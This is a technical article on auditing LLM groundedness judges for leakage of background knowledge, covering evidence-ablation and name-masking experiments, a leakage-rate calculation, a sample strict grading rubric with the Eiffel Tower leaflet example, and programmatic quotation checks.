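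A fact-checker's knowledge can also go out of date. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists the statement that 19 EU member states use the euro as a factual error and corrects the number to 20. That correction is out of date, because Bulgaria became the 21st member state to use the euro in January 2026. A groundedness judge avoids this problem, because an answer of 19 is grounded if the supplied document gives 19, whatever the year.

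Fact-checking and groundedness judging also need different remedies. Sun and colleagues propose running a verifier several times with the evidence and several times without it. If the evidence makes the verdicts sufficiently less consistent, the method discards it and uses the verdict from memory. This improved accuracy for most of the verifiers they tested, and it suits a fact-checker that must handle unreliable search results. In a groundedness judge, it would cause knowledge leakage by design, because the judge would ignore the supplied context in some cases where that context contradicts its memory.

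## When the supporting evidence is removed

A judge that passes the claim "has three visitor levels" may have taken the number from the leaflet or from background knowledge. Deleting the leaflet's line about levels, a test researchers call evidence ablation, helps show which source the judge used. The claim is still true, but the leaflet no longer supports it, so a judge that relies on the leaflet should change its verdict to "unsupported". A judge that relies on background knowledge will probably still pass the claim.

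Removing the supporting evidence is the most direct test of whether a judge accepts true but unsupported claims. Swapping a reference tests whether the judge follows a document that contradicts its background knowledge. A judge that follows a document's false date might still use memory to fill the gap left by a deleted line. Removing evidence also compares two verdicts on the same claim, so differences in wording or difficulty can't explain the result.

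### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

Deng, Cao and colleagues remove evidence repeatedly in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, tests verifiers on claims that the documents either support or refute:

1. The verifier reads a claim and a list of numbered sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and cites the sentences that justify its answer.
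2. The experimenters delete the cited sentences.
3. The verifier judges the same claim again from the sentences that remain. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there have been four removals.

Let $a_0$ be the verifier's accuracy at the start and $a_r$ its accuracy after *r* removals, always measured against the original label. Once the evidence is gone, the right answer is "not enough information", so accuracy measured this way should fall to zero. Three scores describe the fall:

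$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad ER = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}, \qquad IO = 1 - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}.$$

Immediate sensitivity (*IS*) is the share of its initial accuracy that the verifier loses after the first removal. End-state retention (*ER*) is the share it has lost by the fourth removal, so despite the name, a high score means the verifier retained little accuracy. Ideal offset (*IO*) is one minus the average accuracy over the four rounds. A verifier that always depends on the evidence would score 100 percent on all three.

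On FEVER, a dataset of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini started at 87.2 percent accuracy. Its immediate sensitivity was 54.9 percent, so its accuracy fell to 39.3 percent after one removal (87.2 × (1 − 0.549)). Its end-state retention was 78.2 percent, meaning it kept about 22 percent of its initial accuracy after four removals. Immediate sensitivity on FEVER was 75.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 43.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

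The table converts the scores for all four datasets into the share of initial accuracy that each model kept after one removal and after four. SciFact has scientific claims, Climate-FEVER has claims about the climate, and Check-COVID has claims about COVID-19.

| Verifier | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% / 22% | 37% / 1% | 25% / 3% | 34% / 3% |
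| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% / 2% | 24% / 2% | 26% / 3% | 29% / 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% / 5% | 26% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 31% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% / 32% | 52% / 7% | 63% / 27% | 55% / 7% |

Even Llama-3.1-8B lost two thirds of its FEVER accuracy after four removals, and Gemini and Qwen lost nearly all of theirs, so the figures don't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that unmodified models rely more on memory than on the evidence. Memory could still account for a substantial minority of the FEVER verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B kept the most accuracy on FEVER and Climate-FEVER, the two datasets whose evidence comes from Wikipedia, which models probably see often in training. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to the best current judges.

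### Other reasons for an unchanged verdict

A verifier can also keep its verdict because the remaining text still supports the claim. To measure how often this happens, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, deleted sentences or phrases from the evidence for a claim and asked annotators whether the rest was enough to settle it. They told the annotators not to use outside knowledge.

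People reviewed 1,000 cases in which three small trained models all kept their verdicts after part of the evidence was deleted. They found the remaining evidence still sufficient in 570, usually because the deleted text was irrelevant to the claim. For example, deleting "four" from "sentenced to four years in federal prison" doesn't affect a claim that the man was sentenced to federal prison. In the other 430 cases, the models should have changed their verdicts.

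When the models kept their verdicts after a whole sentence was deleted, the remaining evidence was insufficient in 275 of 400 cases, compared with 155 of 600 when only a phrase was deleted. Changed verdicts were much easier to interpret. In another 1,000 cases, all three models switched to "not enough information", and people agreed that the evidence was insufficient in 972 of them.

In Fact-Ablated Evaluation, the first removal also leaves some evidence behind. GPT-4o-mini cited 70.1 percent of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence, so about 30 percent remained in the next round. Other evidence may have remained too, because the annotators only had to mark enough to settle each claim. Immediate sensitivity therefore understates how much a verifier relies on the text.

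The evidence left after a removal doesn't seem to explain the differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cited similar shares of the marked sentences (69.4 and 66.7 percent), but Llama kept 56 percent of its accuracy after one removal and Gemini kept 25 percent.

A verifier may also cite the wrong passage first. On FEVER, 44 percent of the sentences that Llama-3.1-8B cited weren't marked as evidence. In about 8 percent of its correct verdicts, it cited no marked sentence, so the first removal left all the marked evidence in place. These cases are too few to account for the 56 percent.

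Repeating the removal reduces both problems, because a verifier that keeps its verdict usually cites more sentences, which the experimenters then delete too. A verdict that stays the same through four rounds is therefore better evidence that the verifier relied on memory than one that stays the same through a single round. More rounds would add little, because Deng and colleagues found that after four rounds verifiers often cited sentence numbers that didn't exist, which gave the experimenters nothing to delete.

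Some models may avoid neutral verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that rule for or against a claim when the evidence is mixed, even though their instructions allow a neutral verdict and they can often recognise the conflict. With the evidence deleted, such a judge might guess from the claim's wording. In Fact-Ablated Evaluation, verdicts flipped between "support" and "refute" in at most 3 percent of cases. This makes random guessing unlikely, but guesses based on wording would probably also stay the same from round to round.

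### Evidence from inside the models

Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory in the models' internal activity. They ran a verifier with two prompts, one asking it to check claims strictly against a document and one asking it to use general knowledge with no document. For each prompt, they listed the most active neurons, which together accounted for 90 percent of total activation. The two lists overlapped by 73.3 percent. They interpret the neurons found only with the second prompt as a sign that the verifier was using stored knowledge.

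They then measured whether the model's internal state moved towards memory as the evidence disappeared. They recorded the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, just before the model began its answer. Let $h_0$ be this state with all the evidence, $h_r$ the state after *r* removals, and $h_K$ the state when the model answers from general knowledge. The measure is

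$$\cos(h_r - h_0,\; h_K - h_0),$$

which is 1 if the removals push the state directly towards $h_K$ and 0 if they push it in an unrelated direction. For the unmodified verifier, it rose with each removal on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID. The rise was sometimes small, as on SciFact, where the average went from 0.427 to 0.456.

These results fit the memory explanation but don't establish it. The two prompts differ in their instructions and length, so they would probably activate some different neurons even in a model that never used memory to judge documents. Deleting sentences also makes the input more like one with no document. REAL, a version of the model trained to abstain when evidence is missing, drifted less on most datasets, so shorter inputs don't fully explain the drift. But the hidden state just before an answer also reflects the answer. If the unmodified model is about to output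 "support" both times, its two states may be similar regardless of what led to the verdict.

A stronger test would be to switch off the neurons linked to general knowledge and see whether the unsupported verdicts disappear.

### Masking names

Masking the names in a claim leaves the evidence in place but removes a cue that a model could use to recall the answer from training. In Lu and Setiawan's experiment, Qwen3-14B labelled far fewer true claims as true once the names were masked, either because it had lost that cue or because the masked claims were too vague to judge. To separate these explanations, they repeated the test on two other models. Phi-4, like Qwen3-14B, was trained on text from after the events. GPT-2-XL's training data ended in 2017, before 97.5 percent of the claims, so it included almost none of the outcomes.

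They also measured how much masking lowered the probability each model gave to "true". A general shift towards answering "false" should lower this probability about equally for true and false claims, while losing access to remembered facts should lower it more for true ones.

| Model | Recall on true claims, with names | Recall on true claims, masked | Fall in probability, true claims | Fall in probability, false claims |
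|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0.279 | 0.089 |
| phi-4 | 0.277 | 0.039 | 0.250 | 0.075 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.394 | 0.686 | −0.087 | −0.096 |

If vagueness alone made models reject claims, GPT-2-XL's recall should have fallen too, but it rose. Still, GPT-2-XL is a weak control because its accuracy with the names shown was 60.6 percent, worse than calling every claim false, and a more capable model may respond to vague claims differently.

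The comparison of true and false claims is more convincing, although Qwen3-14B already rejected most of the false claims, so their probability had less room to fall. Names helped the model distinguish true claims from false ones. With names, it accepted 42.1 percent of true claims and 15.4 percent of false ones, a difference of 26.7 points. Without names, the difference was 6.8 points. Since the model saw no documents, most of the lost ability probably came from memory, though some may have come from judging what was plausible for a particular person or country.

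For the same reason, the experiment measures how memory affects judgements of truth and does not directly measure groundedness. To adapt it for a groundedness judge, a developer can replace a name with the same invented one in both the document and the claim. If the leaflet and the answer both refer to the "Calder Tower", the leaflet supports the same claims as before, but the judge has no stored facts about the tower.

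Renaming also helps interpret a removal test, because any leftover evidence would support the renamed claim just as well. If the judge still passes "The Eiffel Tower has three visitor levels" after the supporting line is removed, but fails the same claim about the Calder Tower, memory is the likely cause. This test requires that no other details in the renamed document identify the real tower.

### Auditing a judge

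A developer can combine these tests to audit a judge before relying on it. In the main comparison, the judge checks a true claim and a false one that differ in a single detail against several versions of the leaflet.

| Supplied context | "has three visitor levels" | "has five visitor levels" |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaflet | supported | contradicted |
| Leaflet without the line about levels | unsupported | unsupported |
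| No leaflet | unsupported | unsupported |
| Leaflet altered to give five levels | contradicted | supported |

A judge that relied on memory would pass the first claim and fail the second in every row. The audit has five steps:

1. Collect claims that the documents support, including some well-known facts. Write a false version of each, similar in length and wording.
2. Prepare the four contexts for each pair, and have a person confirm that the shortened document no longer settles either claim.
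3. Add true but unsupported claims, such as "named after Gustave Eiffel", to answers that are otherwise grounded. Add matching false claims, such as "named after Victor Hugo", to copies of the same answers.
4. Run the judge several times on every case, with the prompt and settings it will have in use.
5. Repeat the runs on the shortened documents with invented names.

The human check in step 2 is essential. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that pairs each question with one context containing the answer and one without it. They made the second context by having Qwen3-32B rewrite a passage to remove the answer. Two postgraduate students then checked the rewrites and kept only 762 of 1,000 in one set and 791 of 1,000 in another.

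Zhang and colleagues told 39 models to answer questions only from the supplied context and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient. They measured leakage as the probability of giving the correct answer when the context was insufficient, and found some in every model. Within most model families, larger models leaked more. The benchmark tests models that answer questions, not judges, but it shows that newer models can also fill gaps in the context with background knowledge.

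With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.6-27B gave an answer, right or wrong, for 56.6 percent of insufficient contexts, up from 27.9 percent with reasoning turned off. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3.5-9B, whose share fell from 32.1 to 17.3 percent. An audit of a judge with reasoning turned on therefore may not apply to the same judge with reasoning turned off.

The full leaflet is necessary because a judge that called everything unsupported would get every case in the second and third rows right. Judges do sometimes miss evidence they have been given. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined 34 claims that their fact-checker had wrongly labelled "not enough information". The judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and on the other 18 it reached a verdict that the system's automatic validation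 rules overturned. A developer should therefore record the judge's own verdict as well as the system's final output. The audit runs each case several times because Pavlíček and colleagues also found that identical requests could receive different verdicts.

The run with no leaflet shows how well the judge can do without the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw news summaries without the articles had a balanced accuracy of 56.5 percent, little better than guessing. A much higher score would mean the judge can answer many test cases from memory or from their wording. Removing the whole leaflet also ensures that no leftover text supports the claim.

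However, a judge may behave differently when the context is obviously missing. It might abstain when it sees no document but use background knowledge when it sees a leaflet about the right tower. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) includes a control that pairs a claim with the evidence for a different claim, so the judge has text to read but none that helps. Removing only the line about levels from the leaflet is closer to real use than removing the whole document or supplying evidence for another claim.

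The altered leaflet tests for the opposite error, in which a judge rejects a supported claim because the claim conflicts with its background knowledge. The added claims in step 3 test whether the judge detects one unsupported detail in a longer answer.

### Calculating a leakage rate

The leakage rate *L* applies the earlier measure of leakage towards false passes to the shortened documents: it is the share of true claims that the judge passes minus the share of false ones. Suppose a developer tests 200 pairs of claims against shortened documents, and the judge gives these invented results:

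| | False version passed | False version failed |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim passed** | 5 | 29 |
| **True claim failed** | 3 | 163 |

The judge passes 34 of the 200 true claims (17 percent) and 8 of the 200 false ones (4 percent), so the leakage rate is 13 percentage points. Only the pairs with different verdicts affect the result. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the true claim passed, *c* the number in which only the false one passed, and *n* the total number of pairs, then

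$$L = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

where *SE* is the standard error. Here *L* is (29 − 3)/200 = 0.13 and *SE* is 0.027. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval is $L \pm 1.96 \times SE$, or 7.8 to 18.2 points. With the same proportions in only 50 pairs, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 23.5 points, too wide to compare two judges. If the judge runs several times on each claim, the developer should average the runs first, because repeated verdicts on one claim don't count as independent evidence.

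If some documents still contain the supporting evidence after the removal step, a judge that never uses background knowledge can appear to have a high leakage rate. Suppose a fifth of the shortened documents still support the true claim, and the judge correctly passes 94 percent of supported claims. It will pass about 19 percent of the true claims (0.2 × 0.94) and reject their false versions, so its apparent leakage rate will be about 19 points. Repeating the test with invented names would reveal the error, because the rate would stay at about 19 points instead of falling towards zero.

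The rate also depends on the claims in the test, so a developer should report results for famous subjects and private documents separately. A judge can get a rate of zero by failing every claim, so the developer should also report the pass rate for supported claims.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a study of whether models can be made to forget particular facts, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) checked whether their judge relied on outside knowledge. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a fact followed from a set of related facts, and was instructed not to use outside knowledge. The researchers read its responses for 50 facts that the models under study had memorised and found no use of outside knowledge. When they masked parts of the supporting facts at random, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

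That is encouraging, but with no cases found in 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. A judge's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its rating. The researchers had confirmed that the models under study knew the facts, but they had not confirmed this for o4-mini, though as a stronger model it probably knew most of them.

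## Writing a rubric that restricts the evidence, and how far the wording helps

If an audit shows that a judge relies on background knowledge, the rubric is the easiest thing to change. Clearer wording corrects errors caused by ambiguous instructions, but it helps less when a judge has clear instructions and still grades partly from memory.

### What the rubric has to settle

The rubric should name the documents that count as evidence. This is easy with a single leaflet, but an assistant may run several searches before it answers. MLflow, an open-source toolkit for evaluating AI applications, has a groundedness judge that grades each retrieval step separately, according to its *RetrievalGroundedness judge* documentation. Suppose one search finds the leaflet and another finds a notice about the tower's restaurant. An answer that takes one fact from each could fail both checks, although the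 two documents together support all of it. For an assistant like this, the rubric should tell the judge to treat everything retrieved as one body of evidence.

The question and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may also contain facts. If a user mentions that she is bringing two children, the answer can repeat this without support from the leaflet. But if she wrongly assumes the tower opened in 1925 and asks why, the grader shouldn't treat her question as evidence for that year. A workable rule is to treat the question as evidence about the user and what she wants, but not about the subject. The developer can list any facts from the system prompt that count as evidence, such as today's date.

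Published rubrics can be unclear about whether the user's request counts as evidence. Jacovi and colleagues define a grounded response as one grounded in both the request and the document. But their strict template tells the judge to compare each sentence with "the given context" and shows the request under a separate heading. A judge could reasonably mark a detail that appears only in the request as either grounded or ungrounded.

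The rubric also has to state that truth is not the criterion, and it should avoid words that suggest it is. "Accurate", "correct" and "factual" can all mean either "true" or "consistent with the document". The SimpleQA prompt that Lee and colleagues used has the labels "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT", and their firmer version kept them. "Supported" is probably safer because it points the judge to the document.

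The judge needs a separate field for notes so that it can report an error in the documents without changing its verdict. If the leaflet gives the wrong year, the judge can note that the tower opened in 1889 and still pass "opened in 1887". If one page gives 1887 and another gives 1889, the documents don't settle the year. The judge should then mark either date as unsupported if the answer states it as fact, and quote both pages. It should pass an answer that reports the disagreement.

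The rubric should also specify how much common knowledge to allow and what verdict to give when the judge finds no support. A list such as "arithmetic, units and the calendar" leaves less to the judge's discretion than a word like "obvious". The default verdict should be "unsupported", because without a default, a judge that finds nothing about a claim may fall back on how plausible the claim seems.

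### How published rubrics treat outside knowledge

Jacovi and colleagues' strict template forbids world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". It also counts a sentence as unsupported unless the judge can find straightforward, indisputable evidence for or against it. The template doesn't define "trivial", and a language model can recall so many facts that it might consider the origin of the tower's name trivial.

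The rubric in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (Noonan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes no such exception. The system reads documents and builds a knowledge base of short facts, such as "Elon Musk, founded, SpaceX", and a judge checks each fact against its source. The rubric allows paraphrase and direct inference, but the inference must be strictly logical and use only the text. It lists "facts that are only true based on external knowledge" as hallucinations, which covers the claims a judge would pass if its background knowledge leaked into the grading.

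*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether judges favour their own answers, has the most permissive wording. Under its rubric, an answer is unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it isn't based on the context when the task implies that it must be, as in summarization. For other tasks, "the model may use its own knowledge, even if unverifiable".

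AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier* documentation includes a faithfulness prompt for Amazon Bedrock. The judge rates, on a five-point scale, how much of the answer is in the context or can be "easily inferred from the context via common sense knowledge".

The table applies each wording literally to three claims about the tower. "Fail" means that the claim counts against the answer.

| Wording on outside knowledge | "opened in 1889" | "named after Gustave Eiffel" | "opened before the First World War" |
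|---|---|---|---|
| None, unless truly trivial | fail | probably fail | unclear |
| None, and only strictly logical inference | fail | fail | fail |
| Allowed if the task doesn't require grounding | fail | depends on the task | depends on the task |
| Common sense allowed | fail | probably fail | pass |

A claim that contradicts the leaflet fails under all four wordings. The wordings differ on true claims that the leaflet doesn't contain, which a judge is likely to accept because of its background knowledge.

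Spiliopoulou and colleagues' wording suits their data, which mixes summaries with open questions from chatbot users, but it requires the judge to work out from the task whether grounding applies. A judge can't tell from the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" that the developer requires the answer to come from a leaflet, so a groundedness rubric should state that requirement explicitly.

People also find such wording hard to apply consistently. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' annotators rated how much of each answer was in the source or easy to infer from it by common sense. All three annotators agreed on 83 percent of answers, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most answers received high ratings, which lowers alpha, so agreement was probably better than 0.15 suggests.

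A rubric should have the judge check whether the documents support a claim, not where the claim came from. Noonan and colleagues use a second prompt to ask whether an answer is based on retrieved facts, on the model's "own internal knowledge", or on both. A judge usually can't observe this. An answer can also come from the model's internal knowledge and still be grounded, if the same fact appears in the documents.

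Examples in a rubric or its documentation can also fail to show how to grade a claim that is true but missing from the context. In an example from Databricks' *Groundedness judge & scorer* documentation, the context gives only the capital of France, and the judge fails a response that adds that Paris has a population of 10 million. But the city proper has only about two million inhabitants, so a judge that ignored the context could fail the response too. A better example would add something true, such as that Paris lies on the Seine.

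According to Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* documentation, the current version gives a yes-or-no verdict and a rationale that identifies supported and unsupported statements and quotes the context, so developers can see why an answer failed. They can also use a different model as the judge, but it may interpret the same wording differently.

### A complete rubric

The following rubric applies the strict limit on inference but allows arithmetic, unit conversions and calendar facts. It assumes that an extractor has already listed the claims. The judge also receives the original answer so it can work out what words like "it" refer to.

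> You will receive a question, a set of documents, an answer and a list of claims from that answer. Decide whether the documents support each claim, not whether the claim is true, using these rules:
>
> 1. Use only the documents as evidence about the subject. Treat them as one text, and combine passages where necessary.
> 2. Use the question only as evidence of what the user wants and what they report about themselves. You may also use today's date, which is {date}.
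> 3. If you think a document is wrong, describe the mistake under "note", but grade the claim against the document as written.
> 4. You may use the meanings of words, logic, arithmetic, units of measurement and the calendar. Do not use any other outside fact, however well known.
> 5. A claim is supported if it must be true whenever the documents are true, even if its wording differs from theirs. For example, "The shop opened in 1990" supports "In 2000 the shop had been open for ten years". It does not support "The shop opened before the first text message", because that requires an outside fact.
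> 6. Choose "supported" if the documents establish the claim, and "contradicted" if they establish that it is false. Otherwise choose "unsupported", even if you are sure that the claim is true. If passages disagree about the claim, choose "unsupported" and quote both.
> 7. A claim that the documents lack some information is supported if you have checked all of them and the information is missing.
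> 8. Choose "no verdict needed" for greetings, questions and opinions that the answer presents as its own.
> 9. For each claim, give the relevant quotation or "none", a one-sentence reason, the verdict and any note, in that order.
> 10. Pass the answer only if every claim that needs a verdict is supported.

The quotation comes before the verdict so that the judge looks for evidence before it decides. The text-message example in rule 5 shows a true statement that should fail, a case that the Paris example does not settle. The rubric is a starting point, and a developer should test it with the judge that will use it.

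### Running the answer through it

The answer from the extraction example contains three distinct material claims, and its greeting and opinion need no verdict. The table compares the sample rubric with a vague one whose only question is "Is the answer accurate?" The comparison is for a hypothetical judge that follows the sample rubric correctly, knows the facts about the tower, and takes "accurate" to mean "true".

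| Claim | Sample rubric | Vague rubric |
|---|---|---|
| "opened in 1887" | supported (quotes the year; notes that it may be wrong) | inaccurate |
| "named after Gustave Eiffel" | unsupported (no quotation) | accurate |
| "has three visitor levels" | supported (quotes the number of levels) | accurate |
| Whole answer | fail | fail |

Both rubrics fail the answer, so a developer who looked only at the overall grades would see no difference between them. But they fail it because of different claims, which becomes apparent when someone repairs the answer.

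| Repaired answer | Sample rubric | Vague rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1887; three levels | pass | fail |
| Named after Gustave Eiffel; opened in 1889; three levels | fail | pass |

Someone who followed the vague rubric would correct the year and keep the name. The result would be true, but two of its three claims would have no support in the leaflet. A model trained on these grades would learn to correct the documents from memory.

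Other claims test the remaining rules:

| Claim | Rules that decide it | Sample rubric | Vague rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1900 it had been open for 13 years" | 4 and 5 | supported | inaccurate |
| "It has been open for 139 years" | 2 and 4 | supported | inaccurate |
| "It opened before the First World War" | 4 | unsupported | accurate |
| "It opened in 1889" | 3 and 6 | contradicted | accurate |
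| "The leaflet doesn't explain the tower's name" | 7 | supported | accurate |

A judge given the vague rubric could still reach the right verdicts by taking "accurate" to mean "accurate according to the leaflet". But the rubric doesn't specify that reading, so different judges, or the same judge on different claims, may interpret the word differently.

### Whether judges follow an instruction to ignore what they know

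Lee and colleagues tested several ways of prompting GPT-4o in their swapped-reference experiment, where a judge should follow a reference answer even if it is false. In their firm instruction, they warn the judge that the reference may differ from its own knowledge. They tell it to grade "based ONLY on the given gold target and the question" and not to let outside knowledge or personal beliefs override the reference. This covers much of what rules 1 to 4 of the sample rubric do.

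They also tried worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts. In the worked examples, the judge accepted answers that matched a false reference. All the swapped examples used one question, about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. A separate comparison used an older grading prompt by Kamalloo and colleagues.

The table shows the accuracy gap for random (often absurd) swaps and for plausible ones. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. The last two columns are averages over all four question sets.

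| Prompt for GPT-4o | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | Average, random | Average, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Firm instruction | 22.5 | 34.1 | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 41.1 | 5.7 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt | 34.0 | 74.3 | 49.1 | 26.5 |

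The firm instruction reduced the average gap by about a third for random swaps but by less than a tenth for plausible ones. The smaller reduction is more relevant to ordinary documents, because their mistakes are usually plausible. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o had a gap of 34.1 points on SciQ when the reference was a random swap, so it graded at most 66 percent of those pairs correctly.

The warning may have helped more with absurd references because a judge is likely to treat them as mistakes in the data. Telling the judge that the reference may differ from its background knowledge gives it less reason to correct the reference. A plausible reference doesn't look like a mistake to begin with, so the warning would change less.

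Worked examples barely helped with random swaps and widened the gap for plausible swaps on all four question sets. Examples that covered more than one question might have worked better.

Step-by-step reasoning nearly halved the average gap for plausible swaps but raised the gap for random swaps on SciQ to 66.2 points, so accuracy with false references there was at most 33.8 percent. A judge that rejected every true answer contradicting the reference would score at least 50 percent, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least 32 percent of those answers, compared with 14.5 percent under the ordinary prompt. Writing out its reasoning seems to have given GPT-4o more opportunity to recall the real answer and prefer it.

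For a document with believable errors, asking GPT-4o to reason would therefore probably help more than a firmer ban on outside knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested the two separately, so the obvious next step is to combine them.

A poorly chosen prompt can widen the gap more than a firm instruction narrows it. For random swaps on SciQ, Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt raised the gap by 25.6 points over the ordinary prompt, while the firm instruction lowered it by 14.6. A developer who reuses a grading prompt from an earlier project should therefore also test it on false references.

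The published results for these prompts include only the gap. This gap can also narrow because a judge gets worse with true references, so a developer who repeats the test should report both accuracies.

An older experiment shows how an instruction can lower error rates without reducing leakage. McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the statements it was comparing were hypothetical and added, "Ignore the veracity of these statements." They then repeated their test with random premises, where nearly every "yes" is a false pass.

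| Conclusions wrongly accepted | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore truth |
|---|---|---|
| Those the model held true | 41.3% | 39.0% |
| All others | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Difference | 22.5 points | 21.4 points |

Both error rates fell slightly because the model had become a little less likely to accept any conclusion, but it was still 2.2 times as likely to accept a conclusion it already held true as one it did not. On the original pairs, the difference between the two groups grew from 14.0 to 16.5 points. A developer choosing between two rubrics should therefore compare leakage rates on matched true and false claims, because fewer false passes may only mean that the judge is stricter.

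### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are both old, and Lee and colleagues tested the firm instruction only on GPT-4o. The instruction may matter less for stronger models. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets, whether the swaps were random or plausible. Its average gap for random swaps was 2.0 points, compared with 24.2 for GPT-4o with the firm instruction. Changing the judge therefore helped far more than changing the wording, at least for short reference answers.

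Evidence on longer material is mixed. All the models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaked background knowledge despite being explicitly told to use only the supplied context, but they were answering questions rather than grading. Wei and colleagues told an o4-mini judge not to use outside knowledge and found no sign of leakage.

Wording still affects newer models when it invites them to use their own knowledge, as it did with Gemini in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. A developer should therefore look for phrases in the rubric that could do this, such as "use your expertise" or "check the facts", before adding more warnings.

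### What strict wording costs

A judge can follow a strict rubric by failing more claims of every kind, including reasonable inferences. For example, if a document says a building opened in 1887, a judge told to demand indisputable evidence might still fail the claim "In 1900 it had been open for 13 years".

McKenna and colleagues' instruction to ignore truth had a similar drawback in one condition. When labels such as "location X" replaced names, GPT-3.5 accepted 75.7 percent of valid conclusions under the ordinary prompt and 69.3 percent with the instruction. The model had almost no facts to recall about "location X", so the instruction could do little to reduce its reliance on background knowledge and mainly made it reject valid conclusions. With real but randomly chosen names, the instruction raised acceptance slightly.

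Two of the templates that Jacovi and colleagues tested ask for a label and an excerpt for each sentence, but only one also demands strictness and bans world knowledge. With all three judges, the strict template caught more ungrounded responses but also wrongly failed more responses that were grounded.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many responses are ungrounded. Let *u* be that share, $\Delta P$ the fall in the false-pass rate and $\Delta F$ the rise in the false-fail rate. If one false pass does as much harm as *w* false fails, strict wording reduces the total harm when

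$$u \, w \, \Delta P > (1-u)\,\Delta F, \quad \text{or} \quad u > \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta F + w\,\Delta P}.$$

The last two columns give the share of ungrounded responses above which the strict template is better.

| Judge | Extra ungrounded responses caught (of 62) | Extra grounded responses failed (of 344) | Break-even share, *w* = 1 | Break-even share, *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 4 | 8% | 2% |
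| GPT-4o | 13 | 19 | 21% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 16 | 27% | 7% |

If both errors do equal harm and one response in ten is ungrounded, the strict template helps with Gemini but does more harm than good with GPT-4o and Claude. If a false pass is five times as harmful, as it might be in medical or legal work, the strict template is better with all three. These estimates are rough because they depend on the strict template catching only a few more of the 62 ungrounded responses.

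Besides banning world knowledge, the strict template requires the excerpt to establish the whole sentence and includes an extra example of an unsupported claim, so some of the change may come from those additions. The results also don't separate true unsupported claims from false ones, so they can't show whether the stricter judges relied less on memory or just gave more responses failing grades.

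A rubric can reduce this problem by listing the inferences it allows as clearly as those it forbids. Rules 4 and 5 of the sample do this, so a judge that rejects "open for 13 years" is breaking the rubric, not applying it strictly. Before adopting a stricter wording, a developer should test it on supported claims that paraphrase the source, require arithmetic or combine two passages, because an overcautious judge is most likely to reject those.

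## Checks and training that enforce the restriction

An instruction to ignore background knowledge works only if the judge follows it. A developer can also use measures that don't depend on this, such as checking the judge's quotations with a simple program, hiding the names that prompt it to recall facts, or training it to abstain when evidence is missing.

### Matching quotations against the documents

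If the judge has to copy out the passage behind every "supported" verdict, a short program can confirm that the passage exists:

1. The program removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as line breaks, double spaces and curly quotation marks, from both the quotation and the documents.
2. It searches the documents for the quotation.
3. If it finds no match, the judge gets one more chance to quote correctly.
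4. If the second attempt also fails, the verdict becomes "unsupported".

Suppose a judge passes a claim about the origin of the Eiffel Tower's name from memory and supports it with the invented quotation "named after its builder, Gustave Eiffel". The program doesn't find those words in the leaflet, so it overturns the verdict. The program can't make the same mistake, because it has no background knowledge.

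The match has to be exact. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" differs from "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887" by one character in 31, so a program that required only 95 percent similarity would accept a date the judge had corrected from memory.

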